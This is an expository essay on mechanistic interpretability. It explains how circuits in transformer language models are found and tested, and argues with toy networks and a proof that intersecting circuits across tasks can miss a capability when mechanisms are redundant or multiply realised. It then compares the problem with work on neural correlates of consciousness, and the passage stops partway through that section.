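# Redundancy and empty results in circuit finding: can intersecting circuits across tasks identify a capability?

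## What a circuit is and how circuits are compared across tasks

Mechanistic interpretability research studies the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Much of this research is about circuits. A circuit is a set of parts of the network, and the connections between them, that researchers believe produce one behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Most published circuits are for a single narrow task, but researchers often want to find the mechanism behind a general capability that many tasks use, such as arithmetic or grammar. An obvious method is to find a circuit for each of several tasks and keep what the circuits share. However, if the network has several mechanisms that can each provide the capability, the circuits may share nothing, or only parts that every task needs.

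### Components and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a group of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each position separately.

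What matters for circuits is how these parts combine. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as a "residual stream": the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. No head or MLP overwrites the stream. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in. If x is the stream before an attention layer with heads h₁ to hₙ, the stream after that layer is

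x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + hₙ(x)

and the MLP then adds its own output to this sum. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, without affecting one another. After the last layer the model converts the final sum into logits.

Because the outputs add, researchers can remove or replace one head's contribution without changing the other terms of that sum. This makes each head or MLP a component, meaning a part of the network that researchers can remove or alter separately. Addition also means that a contribution stays in the stream unless something later cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can act directly on a head in layer 9. The graph of a transformer therefore has an edge (a connection) from each component to every later component that takes input from the stream, not only to those in the next layer.

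The size of the graph depends on how finely one divides the model. GPT-2 small, an early language model used in much of this work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) searched a graph of it with about 32,000 edges in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied newer models that have between 234 and 1,188 components when divided into heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when divided into single MLP neurons.

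### Finding a circuit

Conmy and colleagues describe the search for a circuit in three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, then choose the graph to search, and finally remove the parts of the graph that the behaviour does not depend on. *MechRL* (2026) still follows these steps.

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The metric is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averages 3.56 over more than 100,000 such sentences, and the right name has the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

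The search also needs a contrasting input that keeps the form of the sentence but removes the information that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names, so that no name is correct. For subject-verb agreement, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) use a closer contrast in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, pairing "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". Their metric is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The choice of contrast strongly affects which components end up in the circuit, because components that do the same thing on both inputs, such as responding to any English sentence about a cabinet, get little or no credit.

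The next step is to score each component. The direct method is ablation, which means replacing the component's output with something uninformative and measuring how much the metric changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over a reference set of texts, or the component's value on the contrasting input. Wang and colleagues found that replacing with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. Conmy and colleagues prefer the contrasting value, arguing that zeros and averages can push the model into states it would never normally reach.

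Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each component, it tries deleting each incoming edge in turn and removes the edge permanently if the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Users can choose the order in which ACDC tries the edges, and this order affected the result in one of the paper's cases.

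Ablating edges one at a time requires a run of the model for each edge, which is expensive in larger models, so most recent studies estimate the effect from gradients. The usual method is EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). For an edge from component i to component j, the score is

(output of i on the clean input − output of i on the contrasting input) · (average gradient of the metric at j)

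The first factor is how much the sender's output differs between the two inputs. The second is how sensitive the metric is to a change at the receiver, averaged over several points on the straight line between the inputs because the sensitivity at any single point can mislead. Researchers average the scores over a dataset, rank the edges and keep those above a cut-off they choose, so which edges belong to the circuit is partly their decision. Kisako and colleagues use 500 input pairs per task and three cut-offs: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest set that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour.

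### Testing a circuit

The first test of a circuit is faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Let m(C) be the metric when only circuit C runs normally, m(M) the metric for the whole model, and m(∅) the metric with every component ablated. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the common form

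faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

so that 1 means a full match and 0 means no better than nothing. Values above 1 occur, since a model can contain components that work against the right answer and a circuit may omit them. Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the gap between m(M) and m(C). Their IOI circuit of 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's score.

A faithful circuit can still leave a lot out. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical and separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough for the task. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, yet an account that mentions only C₁ misses half the machinery. Their criterion of completeness is meant to catch this. A circuit C is complete if it and the model remain alike under further damage: for every subset K of C,

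|m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

should be small. Take C₁ as the proposed circuit and let K be all of it. The circuit is now empty and fails, while the model still has C₂ and succeeds, so C₁ is incomplete.

The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so nobody can check them all. When Wang and colleagues drew subsets at random or removed whole classes of heads, their IOI circuit, the best known in the field, looked complete. They then used a greedy search for bad cases and found subsets with a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their hardest test.

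Later researchers often use a test that takes less compute. They delete the circuit from the model and check whether the model then fails the task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this test. It measures a different property. If a task needs two heads working together, deleting either one makes the model fail, so a "circuit" of one head passes the test even though it cannot do the task by itself.

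The third criterion, minimality, requires that a circuit contain nothing irrelevant, and it also has two versions. Wang and colleagues count a component as relevant if removing some set of other components makes it matter. C₁ and C₂ together pass this test, because every part of C₁ becomes indispensable once C₂ is removed. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, instead favour the smallest circuit that performs the task, which excludes either C₁ or C₂ but gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Automatic methods mostly follow the second version, since they reward small circuits.

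### From one circuit per task to a circuit for a capability

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is intersection over union (the Jaccard index), which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of equal size that share half their edges score one third. Researchers also measure cross-task faithfulness by running the model on task A while ablating everything outside the circuit for task B. Kisako and colleagues report both measures, because circuits with few edges in common may still support each other's tasks. Cross-task faithfulness can also show that one task contains another. Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols, and found that the circuit for "echo", which repeats a string's last symbol, also did well at plain copying.

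The intersection method goes a step beyond measuring overlap:

1. Choose several tasks that draw on the capability.
2. Find one circuit for each task.
3. Keep only the components that belong to every circuit.
4. Read what is left as the capability's circuit.

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) carries out the first three steps at the level of neurons. It lists the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks and counts those on all seven lists. If the lists were random, a given neuron would appear on all of them with probability 0.005⁷, or less than one in a thousand trillion, so the neurons that do appear on every list are very unlikely to be there by chance. But the comparison can't show whether they serve legal reasoning or whatever any task in English requires, and the study concludes that in some models they play a general role.

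Most of the risk lies in the fourth step, which assumes that all the tasks use the same implementation of the capability and that each search found all of it. This step also requires a way to exclude shared infrastructure, the components that almost every task needs regardless of the capability it tests. When Li and Subramani intersected the circuits for six rather different tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, they found 17 shared components, 14 of which were whole MLP blocks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also attributes the overlap between its tasks to an "MLP backbone" that runs through the full depth of the model.

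A shared component also doesn't have to do the same work in each task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) separates two ways a shared head may change between tasks: which facts it responds to, and how its output affects later components. Intersecting the circuits detects neither change, because it shows only that the head appears in each circuit.

### Three meanings of "active"

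More loosely, the method keeps the components that are "active" on every task. "Active" can mean that a component has a non-zero activation, has a high attribution score, or is causally necessary for the task, and the result depends heavily on which meaning is used.

Taken literally, a component is active when its output is not zero. By that definition, almost everything in an ordinary "dense" transformer is active on almost every input. An attention head takes a weighted average in which every weight is positive, so its output is practically never exactly zero, and the smooth activation functions in most current models rarely give a neuron an output of exactly zero. Intersecting the active components would therefore return nearly the whole network for any choice of tasks. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most neurons in Llama3-3B and Qwen3-4B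 stay inactive while a few are active on 15 tasks at once, and presents those few as a sign of reusable basic abilities. In such models "inactive" has to mean close to zero, so the size of the shared set depends on the threshold chosen.

Sparse features pose the opposite difficulty. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands, so most features are exactly zero on any given token. If each of six tasks used a random 1% of 16,000 features, the expected number common to all six would be 16,000 × 0.01⁶, which is less than one ten-millionth of a feature. Real features are not random, and some appear on nearly every text, but sparsity alone can produce an empty intersection.

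Attribution scores avoid both extremes for a single task, since every ranking has a top 5%, but several rankings may not agree. Li and Subramani found disagreement even within one task, when they extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples. Some heads and MLP blocks appeared in all 1,000 circuits, but almost no neurons did. A high score is also only an estimate of importance. Their neuron-level circuit for IOI consisted of neurons that scored highly on at least half of the examples, and deleting all of them did not change the model's accuracy on the task.

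The strictest sense is causal need, meaning that removing the component hurts performance on the task. Even this depends on which other components have been removed. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did IOI well after they removed any one MLP other than the first, but could not do it at all after they removed all eleven MLPs beyond the first. Testing those eleven one at a time would therefore miss that the model needs them as a group. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, can also hide a causal need.

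### Redundancy, empty results and multiple realisation

Redundancy is a problem when two or more mechanisms in a network can each serve the same function in a task. A circuit-finding method then leaves some of them out, or selects among them based on factors unrelated to the network's design, such as the order of the search.

The empty-system problem arises when the circuits for different tasks share no components. The intersection method then returns an empty set for a capability that the network demonstrably has.

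Wang and colleagues' imaginary model shows how the redundancy problem arises. Suppose ACDC tries the edges of C₁ first. Deleting them changes nothing, because C₂ can still perform the task, so ACDC removes them. When it then tries the edges of C₂, no substitute is left, so it keeps them. If it had tried C₂ first, it would have kept C₁. Chen and colleagues, who analyse such alternatives as OR gates, conclude that greedy searches of this kind recover only some of the alternatives and that simple gradient scoring recovers none. If the search keeps C₁ on one task and C₂ on another, the intersection contains neither, although either could perform both tasks.

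Redundancy is easy to confuse with multiple realisation, in which different components carry out the same function on different tasks or in different networks. Rai and colleagues give a likely case inside a single model. They asked Qwen2.5-7B which object was in which box, and varied the object's position in the list from first to eighth. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Across all their tasks and models, they compared 136 pairs of such variants. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other's questions, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. The 7 are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, because in the 86 one mechanism may contain the other.

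We can't tell from this whether the model has a spare mechanism for the first position. To find out, we would have to delete the first circuit from the whole model and check whether the model can still answer. If it can, it has redundant mechanisms, and a search that lists all the alternatives for each task might find one that the tasks share. With pure multiple realisation, a better search would not help, because the intersection would be empty even if every task's circuit were exactly right.

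## When an intersection must be empty or misleading

A toy network is enough to show how the intersection method fails. It has a component E, which is shared infrastructure, such as the early layers that turn tokens into something later layers can use. T₁, T₂ and so on each serve a single task, perhaps by recognising how that task phrases its questions. A and B are interchangeable copies of the mechanism behind the capability, which we can take to be addition. The network succeeds at task i when it has

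E and Tᵢ and (A or B)

and fails otherwise. A minimal sufficient set is a set of components that is enough for the task and stops being enough if it loses any member. Each task here has exactly two, {E, Tᵢ, A} and {E, Tᵢ, B}.

Saturation can make a real network behave as if it contained an "or". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two neurons that each push a third close to its maximum. When both are active, the second adds almost nothing, so removing either one changes little. Mueller cautioned that nobody had yet shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so ablating any one component makes a detectable difference. Chen and colleagues have since found connections in GPT-2 small that behave more like the toy example. On the IOI task, removing one edge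 from a group they had classed as an OR gate barely changed the output, and the edges in such groups came almost entirely from heads with the same function.

### Three ways to miss the capability

Suppose a circuit search returns {E, T₁, A} for task 1 and {E, T₂, B} for task 2, and both circuits are perfectly faithful and minimal. A researcher who takes their intersection, {E}, to be the circuit for addition will wrongly attribute addition to the part of the model that reads tokens. No faithfulness test on either circuit will reveal the mistake.

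A search can work correctly and still keep only one edge of an OR gate. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest set of edges with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate, which can be any of them. Search order can determine which one is kept. In Edge Pruning, a method that learns an on-off mask for every edge, the masks' starting values also influence the choice.

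Leftovers like E also appear in real models. Li and Subramani found three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B that were in the circuits for all six of their tasks. One behaves as an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on a token with little content. Another attends to the tokens that matter for the task, putting 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in IOI. This is useful, but it isn't a mechanism specific to addition or to finding indirect objects.

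A researcher who suspects that the intersection is mostly infrastructure may subtract the circuit for a control task, which has a similar format but needs no addition. The control's circuit is {E, T꜀}, where T꜀ is its task-specific part. Subtracting this from {E} leaves the empty set, so the method returns nothing for a capability that the network used on both addition tasks. The subtraction is not at fault, because if the search had kept A both times, the intersection would have been {E, A} and the subtraction would have left {A}.

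The researcher could also skip the search and ablate components one at a time. Removing E or T₁ makes task 1 fail. Removing only A or only B does not, because the other copy is still there. Single ablations therefore miss both copies on every task, however precise the measurements are.

Testing pairs would expose them. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, propose a score for this in their work on simulated fly nervous systems. If the intact network has no damage, the score for a pair is

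γ = damage from removing both − damage from removing the first − damage from removing the second

If failure counts as 1 and success as 0, A and B score 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, whereas E and T₁ score 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive score marks components that the network can lose separately but not together. It is hard to know which pairs to test, because GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. If there were a third copy of the mechanism, every pair of copies would also score 0.

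### The chance that a copy survives

How often the intersection loses the capability depends on how the search chooses between copies. Suppose there are m copies, and the search picks one at random, independently, for each of k tasks. The pick for the first task can be any copy. Each of the other k − 1 tasks then has a 1 in m chance of matching it, so the chance that some copy is in all k circuits is

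(1/m)ᵏ⁻¹ = m¹⁻ᵏ

With two copies, the chance that the capability survives the intersection is 1 in 2 for two tasks and 1 in 16 for five. With three copies and five tasks, it is 1 in 81. Researchers add tasks to remove task-specific parts, but in the toy example, two tasks already do that, and each further task only makes the capability less likely to survive.

A real capability probably has several steps, each of which may have its own spare. Suppose there are ten steps with two copies each, and each of five tasks yields a circuit that includes one copy of every step, chosen independently at random. The expected number of steps that survive the intersection is 10/16, and there is about a 48% chance that at least one does. The result is then a fragment of the capability, usually a single step. This may be worse than an empty result, because a small set of components that every task uses is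 what the researcher hoped to find.

Random choice is a pessimistic assumption. If the search keeps A with probability p on each task and B otherwise, a copy survives intersection across k tasks with probability pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 59% for p = 0.9 and five tasks. The search will keep A every time if it always tests B for deletion first, or if it picks the smallest circuit and A has fewer parts than B. *ExplAIner* (2026), which is about explaining a classifier's decisions by its input features, has a similar example in which features 1 and 2 are enough for the decision, and so are features 1, 3 and 4. A search for the smallest explanation would pick features 1 and 2 every time.

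In these cases the method returns {E, A}, which is a stable answer and includes a mechanism that really can add. But the researcher would be wrong to expect that deleting A will stop the network from adding. Agreement across tasks is weak evidence against a spare copy if the same search, with the same built-in preferences, produced all the circuits. (Disagreement is not proof of one either, since measurement noise alone can empty an intersection.)

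### Why listing every circuit does not help

Even if the search listed both minimal sufficient sets for every task and intersected them all, the result would still be {E}, so stopping at one circuit per task is not the cause. The result follows from a general fact. Let M be the whole network, and call a component t individually necessary if M without t fails. If adding components never turns success into failure, then t belongs to every minimal sufficient set exactly when t is individually necessary.

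The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose M without t fails, and imagine a minimal sufficient set Z that leaves t out. Z lies entirely within M without t. Adding the remaining components of M without t to Z cannot hurt, so M without t succeeds. This is a contradiction, so every minimal sufficient set contains t.
2. Suppose M without t succeeds. Delete further components from it, one at a time, for as long as some deletion leaves it successful. The network is finite, so this must stop, and it stops at a set that fails if it loses any member. That set is a minimal sufficient set without t.

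Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) prove this for a classifier's input features in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, and the argument carries over unchanged. Other fields have the same result. One aim of rough set theory is to find the smallest set of columns that preserves a table's information, and *Heuristic algorithms for finding distribution reducts in probabilistic rough set model* (2015) defines the "core" as the set of indispensable columns and notes that every minimal set includes it.

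Intersecting all the circuits for a task gives the same list as ablating components one at a time, the test that missed both A and B. It also takes far more computation. Single ablations need only one test per component, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that even counting the minimal sufficient circuits of bounded size in a multilayer perceptron is #P-complete, so nobody expects a fast general algorithm for it. Intersecting all the circuits for several tasks leaves only the components that are individually necessary for every task. In the toy example, that is {E} whenever there are two or more tasks.

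The copies don't have to be exact, or even able to work alone. Huang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when at least two of three features are 1. If all three are 1, any two of them are enough, so the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. No feature is in all three sets, so their intersection is empty. Similarly, if a network could add using any two of three partial mechanisms, the intersection would contain none of them.

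The word "necessary" can mislead here because Adolfi and colleagues describe a necessary circuit in two ways. In a diagram, it is the set of units that all minimal sufficient circuits share, an idea they connect to research on circuits shared between tasks. Their formal definition is looser and requires only a set that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit. In the toy example, {E} fits both descriptions, while {A, B} fits only the formal one, as a blocking set. {A, B} contains exactly the components that the intersection leaves out.

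Necessity also depends on what counts as success, because the proof treats each circuit as either succeeding or failing, while real performance comes in degrees. Mahdavi and colleagues give an example from a simulated walking circuit, scored from 0 to 1. Removing one neuron lowers the score by 0.912, but putting another neuron in its place reduces the drop to 0.078. If the researcher tolerates a drop of 0.10, the two neurons are alternatives and neither belongs to every sufficient set. If the tolerance is 0.05, the circuit with the substitute is no longer sufficient.

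### Components that oppose the correct answer

The assumption that adding components never hurts holds automatically for the explanations that Huang and colleagues study. In their definition, a set of features explains a decision if fixing those features guarantees the decision whatever values the others take, so fixing more features can only rule out possibilities. Adding a component back to a circuit can hurt, because it replaces one particular value with another, and the restored value may push the model towards the wrong answer.

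Suppose that in the toy model A and B each add 2 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and a new component N subtracts 3. The network succeeds if E and Tᵢ are present and the total is above zero. The full network scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and succeeds. Removing either A or B lowers the score to −1 and the network fails, so each copy is now individually necessary. Yet {E, Tᵢ, A} and {E, Tᵢ, B} each score 2, so both are still minimal sufficient sets, and the intersection still contains neither copy.

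The first half of the proof fails because adding components back can hurt. For example, {E, Tᵢ, B} succeeds, but adding N makes it fail. The second half still holds because it doesn't use the assumption. So in any network, the intersection of all minimal sufficient sets can be smaller than the set of individually necessary components, but never larger. Opposing components make the method more likely to return too few components.

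*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Six components each output a 0 or a 1, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first component, v₁, computes the right answer alone. Adding v₂ makes the answer wrong, and adding v₃, which has the same output as v₂, makes it right again. Working through the rest of the example, we find that each of the first five components is necessary, because removing it alone from the whole network makes the output wrong. But {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both minimal sufficient sets, and they share no components.

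Opposing components are common in language models. In GPT-2 small, researchers studying narrow tasks such as IOI kept finding heads that lowered the correct answer's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains what one of these heads does. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which helps the model predict "war". This improves predictions on ordinary text, but in IOI the correct answer is a name that has already appeared, so the head lowers the correct answer's logit.

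More recent models have such heads too. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that ablating a few attention heads in SmolLM3, a small open model, raised its accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 83.5%. Gains on three other benchmarks were 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. The search tried only small subsets of heads that had looked promising individually, so it may have missed better subsets.

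*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing a few heads gave a 15-billion-parameter model up to 271 more correct predictions on one task. Zeroing hundreds in a 3-billion-parameter model turned every correct prediction into a wrong one. The paper attributes the gain to removing some of several competing circuits, which settles the competition, and the collapse to removing the last one. That would fit the toy well, but the experiment did not identify the circuits, and removing hundreds of heads could just as easily destroy shared infrastructure.

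How much this matters depends on the metric. In the toy with N, suppose a circuit has to match the full network's logit difference of 1, not just get the answer right. A alone gives 2 and A with B gives 4, so the only sufficient set is {E, Tᵢ, A, B, N}. A and B are no longer redundant, and intersecting the circuits across tasks returns both copies, along with E and N. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has a separate score for each goal. One favours components that help with the task, and the other measures how closely the circuit matches the model, so strong negative effects count too. In practice, finding N may not improve the second score. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that if a method correctly ranks opposing components as important, it will include them in its circuits, which then perform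 badly and score worse.

Researchers can restore the assumption with a stricter test of faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues prove that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added, provided that faithfulness must hold for every input in a region and for every value, or mixture of values, that the ablated components can have on inputs from a region at least as large. Feature explanations had this guarantee from the start. The theorem then applies, but it implies that the intersection contains only individually necessary components, so A and B would still be missing if either were enough without the other.

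### Taking the union instead

An obvious alternative is to take the union, which keeps every component that appears in at least one task's circuit. The union is empty only if all the circuits are. If there are two redundant copies of a component and each circuit includes one of them, the union contains both copies exactly when the intersection contains neither. With five circuits and the copy in each chosen at random, this happens 15 times in 16.

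But the union also collects every task-specific part. For five tasks it is usually {E, A, B, T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄, T₅}, where only two of the eight components are involved in addition. With fifty tasks it would be two of 53. Subtracting a control task removes E but leaves all the Ts. Testing the union doesn't help to trim it either. When adding components never hurts, the union succeeds at every task, but so does the whole network. In the toy example, A and B differ from the Ts because each can serve any task. A union of one circuit per task doesn't record this, because B may appear in only one of the five circuits, just like T₁.

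### When an empty answer is correct

Now change the wiring so that task 1 can use only A and task 2 can use only B:

task 1 succeeds with E and T₁ and A

task 2 succeeds with E and T₂ and B

This is multiple realisation without redundancy. A search may return the same two circuits as before, {E, T₁, A} and {E, T₂, B}, even though the two networks respond differently to ablation.

| | Either copy serves any task | One copy per task |
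|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets for task 1 | {E, T₁, A} and {E, T₁, B} | {E, T₁, A} |
| Minimal sufficient sets for task 2 | {E, T₂, A} and {E, T₂, B} | {E, T₂, B} |
| Task 1 after removing A | succeeds | fails |
| Task 2 after removing A | succeeds | succeeds |
| Task 1 with only E, T₁ and B | succeeds | fails |

In the second network, nothing remains after the researcher subtracts E. This result is correct at the level of components, because no component does addition for both tasks. In a mixed case, task 1 could use either copy but task 2 could use only B. A search that found the alternatives for task 1 could then recover B as a shared mechanism.

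It can be hard to tell which kind of network one has. Mahdavi and colleagues searched for small sufficient circuits for two tasks in a fly simulation and found solutions of 155 and 149 neurons. Each includes its task's input and motor neurons, which the search cannot remove. Among 11 neurons that it could remove, the solutions share only 3. They conclude that the task changes which neurons the simulation needs. They may be right, but these are the best solutions their search found, and the walking circuit has substitutes at a looser tolerance, so part of the difference could come from which of several workable neurons the search kept. Running each task with the other's neurons, as in the last row of the table, would help settle this.

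If the mechanisms really are separate, we still have to decide whether A and B perform the same function. Suppose the sums are written in digits in task 1 and in words in task 2. A turns "7" and "5" into 12, and B does the same with "seven" and "five". Both compute addition, so it makes sense to call them two implementations of one capability. But A might look up memorised sums while B adds digit by digit, carrying as it goes. They would then be different algorithms, and would agree on small numbers but disagree on large ones.

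A researcher could test this by running task 2 with A's output, computed from the same sum, in place of B's. If the network still answers correctly, A and B produce the same quantity in a form that task 2's later components can read. If the network fails, A may compute something else, or it may compute the same sum but write it to the residual stream in a direction that nothing in task 2 reads.

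## The same problem in philosophy and neuroscience

Philosophers and neuroscientists faced this problem before anyone looked for circuits in language models. They wanted to know which part of the brain is responsible for a mental capacity, such as feeling pain or reading a word aloud, and had to decide what to conclude if more than one part could produce it.

### Minimal sufficient systems

A neural correlate of consciousness is, roughly, the part of the brain whose activity goes with a conscious experience. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* (Fink, 2016) traces the term's popularity to Francis Crick, who wrote in 1994 that a person might see red if and only if certain neurons behave in a certain way. That would make the activity sufficient and necessary for the experience.

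Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, drops the second requirement, necessity. Suppose a certain state of system M is enough for pain, so is a certain state of system N, and the two states don't always occur together. Both systems seem to count as neural correlates of pain, but neither is necessary, because a person can feel pain through the other.

Sufficiency alone is too weak a criterion, since the state of the whole brain is sufficient for any experience the person is having. Chalmers therefore asks for a minimal system, whose states are sufficient for the corresponding conscious states and which has no smaller part that is also sufficient. This is close to the minimal sufficient set of the toy network. A conscious state may have several such systems, and only experiments can show how many.

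The two ideas differ in how they treat the rest of the system. Circuit researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, so a working circuit has to include the shared infrastructure. Chalmers requires a system to be sufficient only under certain conditions, mainly a normally working brain, because hardly anyone thinks that a piece of visual cortex would see anything on its own. The rest of the brain then counts as background. By this standard, A alone would be a minimal system in the toy network, with E and Tᵢ as background. This excludes E, but only because the researcher has already decided which parts to hold constant.

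### Redundant copies and the union

Chalmers also raises the redundancy problem. If many cells in a visual area represent the same content, several small groups of them might each be sufficient. The whole area is then not minimal, and each small group counts as a separate correlate. Chalmers proposes taking the union of the minimal systems when their states are wholly correlated with one another. If their states can vary independently, Chalmers argues, they will not all consistently match consciousness, and the correlate will turn out to be the whole area or some key part of it.

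Suppose two copies, A and B, can each be on or off, and pain occurs exactly when at least one is on. If they always switch together, the state of either one predicts pain perfectly. If they can differ, B sometimes produces pain while A is off. We then can't tell whether the person is in pain just from knowing that A is off, but we can tell from the states of A and B together.

This argument works only if every state of a system, including the off state, matches a conscious state. M and N in the earlier example don't meet that condition, because M can be off while N causes pain, yet Chalmers counts both as correlates. So two copies that vary independently count as two correlates if the definition covers only the state sufficient for pain, and as one if it covers all of the system's states.

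The union can also merge systems that are not copies. In ordinary viewing, the retina, the first visual area of the cortex (V1) and the inferior temporal cortex all carry information about what the person sees, because each stage drives the next. Chalmers discusses this as a reason to test unusual inputs. When Logothetis and colleagues showed each of a monkey's eyes a different image, many V1 cells responded to the image the monkey did not report seeing, while cells in the inferior temporal cortex mostly followed the report. Without experiments like this, a union of correlated systems could include stages that only pass the signal along.

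### When data can identify a minimal system

Kleiner (2025), in *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, takes the stricter reading, in which every state of the system must match a conscious state. The paper is purely theoretical. It starts from co-activation data, which are records of the brain states and conscious states that occurred together, and works out what they can prove:

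1. For each candidate system, list which of its states occurred with which conscious states. "None of the experiences under study" counts as a conscious state here.
2. Discard any system with a state that occurred with two different conscious states, since that state cannot be sufficient for either. Also discard any system whose states could only ever indicate "none".
3. Among the systems that remain, pick those that contain no smaller remaining system.

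Kleiner proves that a system picked in this way is a neural correlate if the data are of "full measure" for it, meaning that they include every pairing of its states with conscious states that can occur. The proof relies on the fact that new data can eliminate candidates but never bring one back. A system with full measure has no new pairings left to find, so further data can't eliminate it. It also remains minimal, because the smaller systems inside it have already failed. Researchers need complete data only on that system, not on the rest of the brain.

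If the two copies, A and B, vary independently, A can be off whether or not there is pain, so step 2 discards A. It discards B for the same reason. Pain is absent only when both are off, so the pair passes and the method returns {A, B}.

If A and B can never differ, each passes the test on its own, and by the theorem both are correlates. So there can be more than one minimal system.

The hard case is when the copies can differ but never did during the experiment. A then looks like a perfect correlate only because the data include no case of pain with A off. Kleiner suggests checking that every state of the system and every conscious state appears somewhere in the data. That check would miss this error, since A on, A off, pain and no pain all appear. Kleiner also uses statistical tests to limit how often researchers miss a pairing, but those tests can't make up for a situation the experiment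 never created.

### Whether there has to be a single correlate

Fink agrees that no particular neural activity should count as necessary. People don't notice the death of individual neurons, some patients regain abilities after brain damage, and nobody has ruled out conscious machines. But Fink objects that scientists are looking for a unique correlate. Crick, Koch and others write about "the" neural correlate of consciousness and argue over which candidate is the real one. A definition based on sufficiency can only identify "a" correlate, because uniqueness requires a necessary condition.

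This is weak evidence by itself, since scientists might write "the" out of habit. Two of Fink's other points are more serious. If the known correlate of pain is only sufficient for it, an anaesthetist who finds the correlate inactive can't conclude that the patient is not in pain, because some other system might be producing it. Theories that give only sufficient conditions are also hard to test against each other. For example, one theory links consciousness to recurrent processing, in which later stages feed information back to earlier ones, and another links it to information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate. If each theory gives only a sufficient condition, both could be true, and no experiment could support one by refuting the other.

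Fink's solution is to require a shared feature at a more abstract level. Each neural event is merely sufficient for an experience, but all the events that produce that type of experience, and no others, share the feature. Two pain systems could then have no neurons in common and still both use recurrent processing. Similarly, two addition mechanisms with no shared components could use the same method of calculation. Fink concedes that such a feature may not exist, or may be too complicated for anyone to find.

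### Mechanisms that contribute together

Another way to do without necessary parts is to ask how reliably mechanisms contribute alongside one another. Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, defends an account of this kind. It grew out of a debate over whether a person's mind can include tools such as a phone, which requires some way to tell which mechanisms belong to a mind. On this account, a cognitive system consists of mechanisms that contribute, in overlapping subsets, to many kinds of intelligent behaviour. Slightly condensed, the steps are:

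1. Take all the mechanisms that have made a distinctive contribution to any intelligent behaviour, and form every set of two or more.
2. For each kind of behaviour, split each set in two in every possible way. Find the probability that one part contributes, given that everything in the other part does.
3. Rank these probabilities and keep the sets above a natural gap in the ranking.
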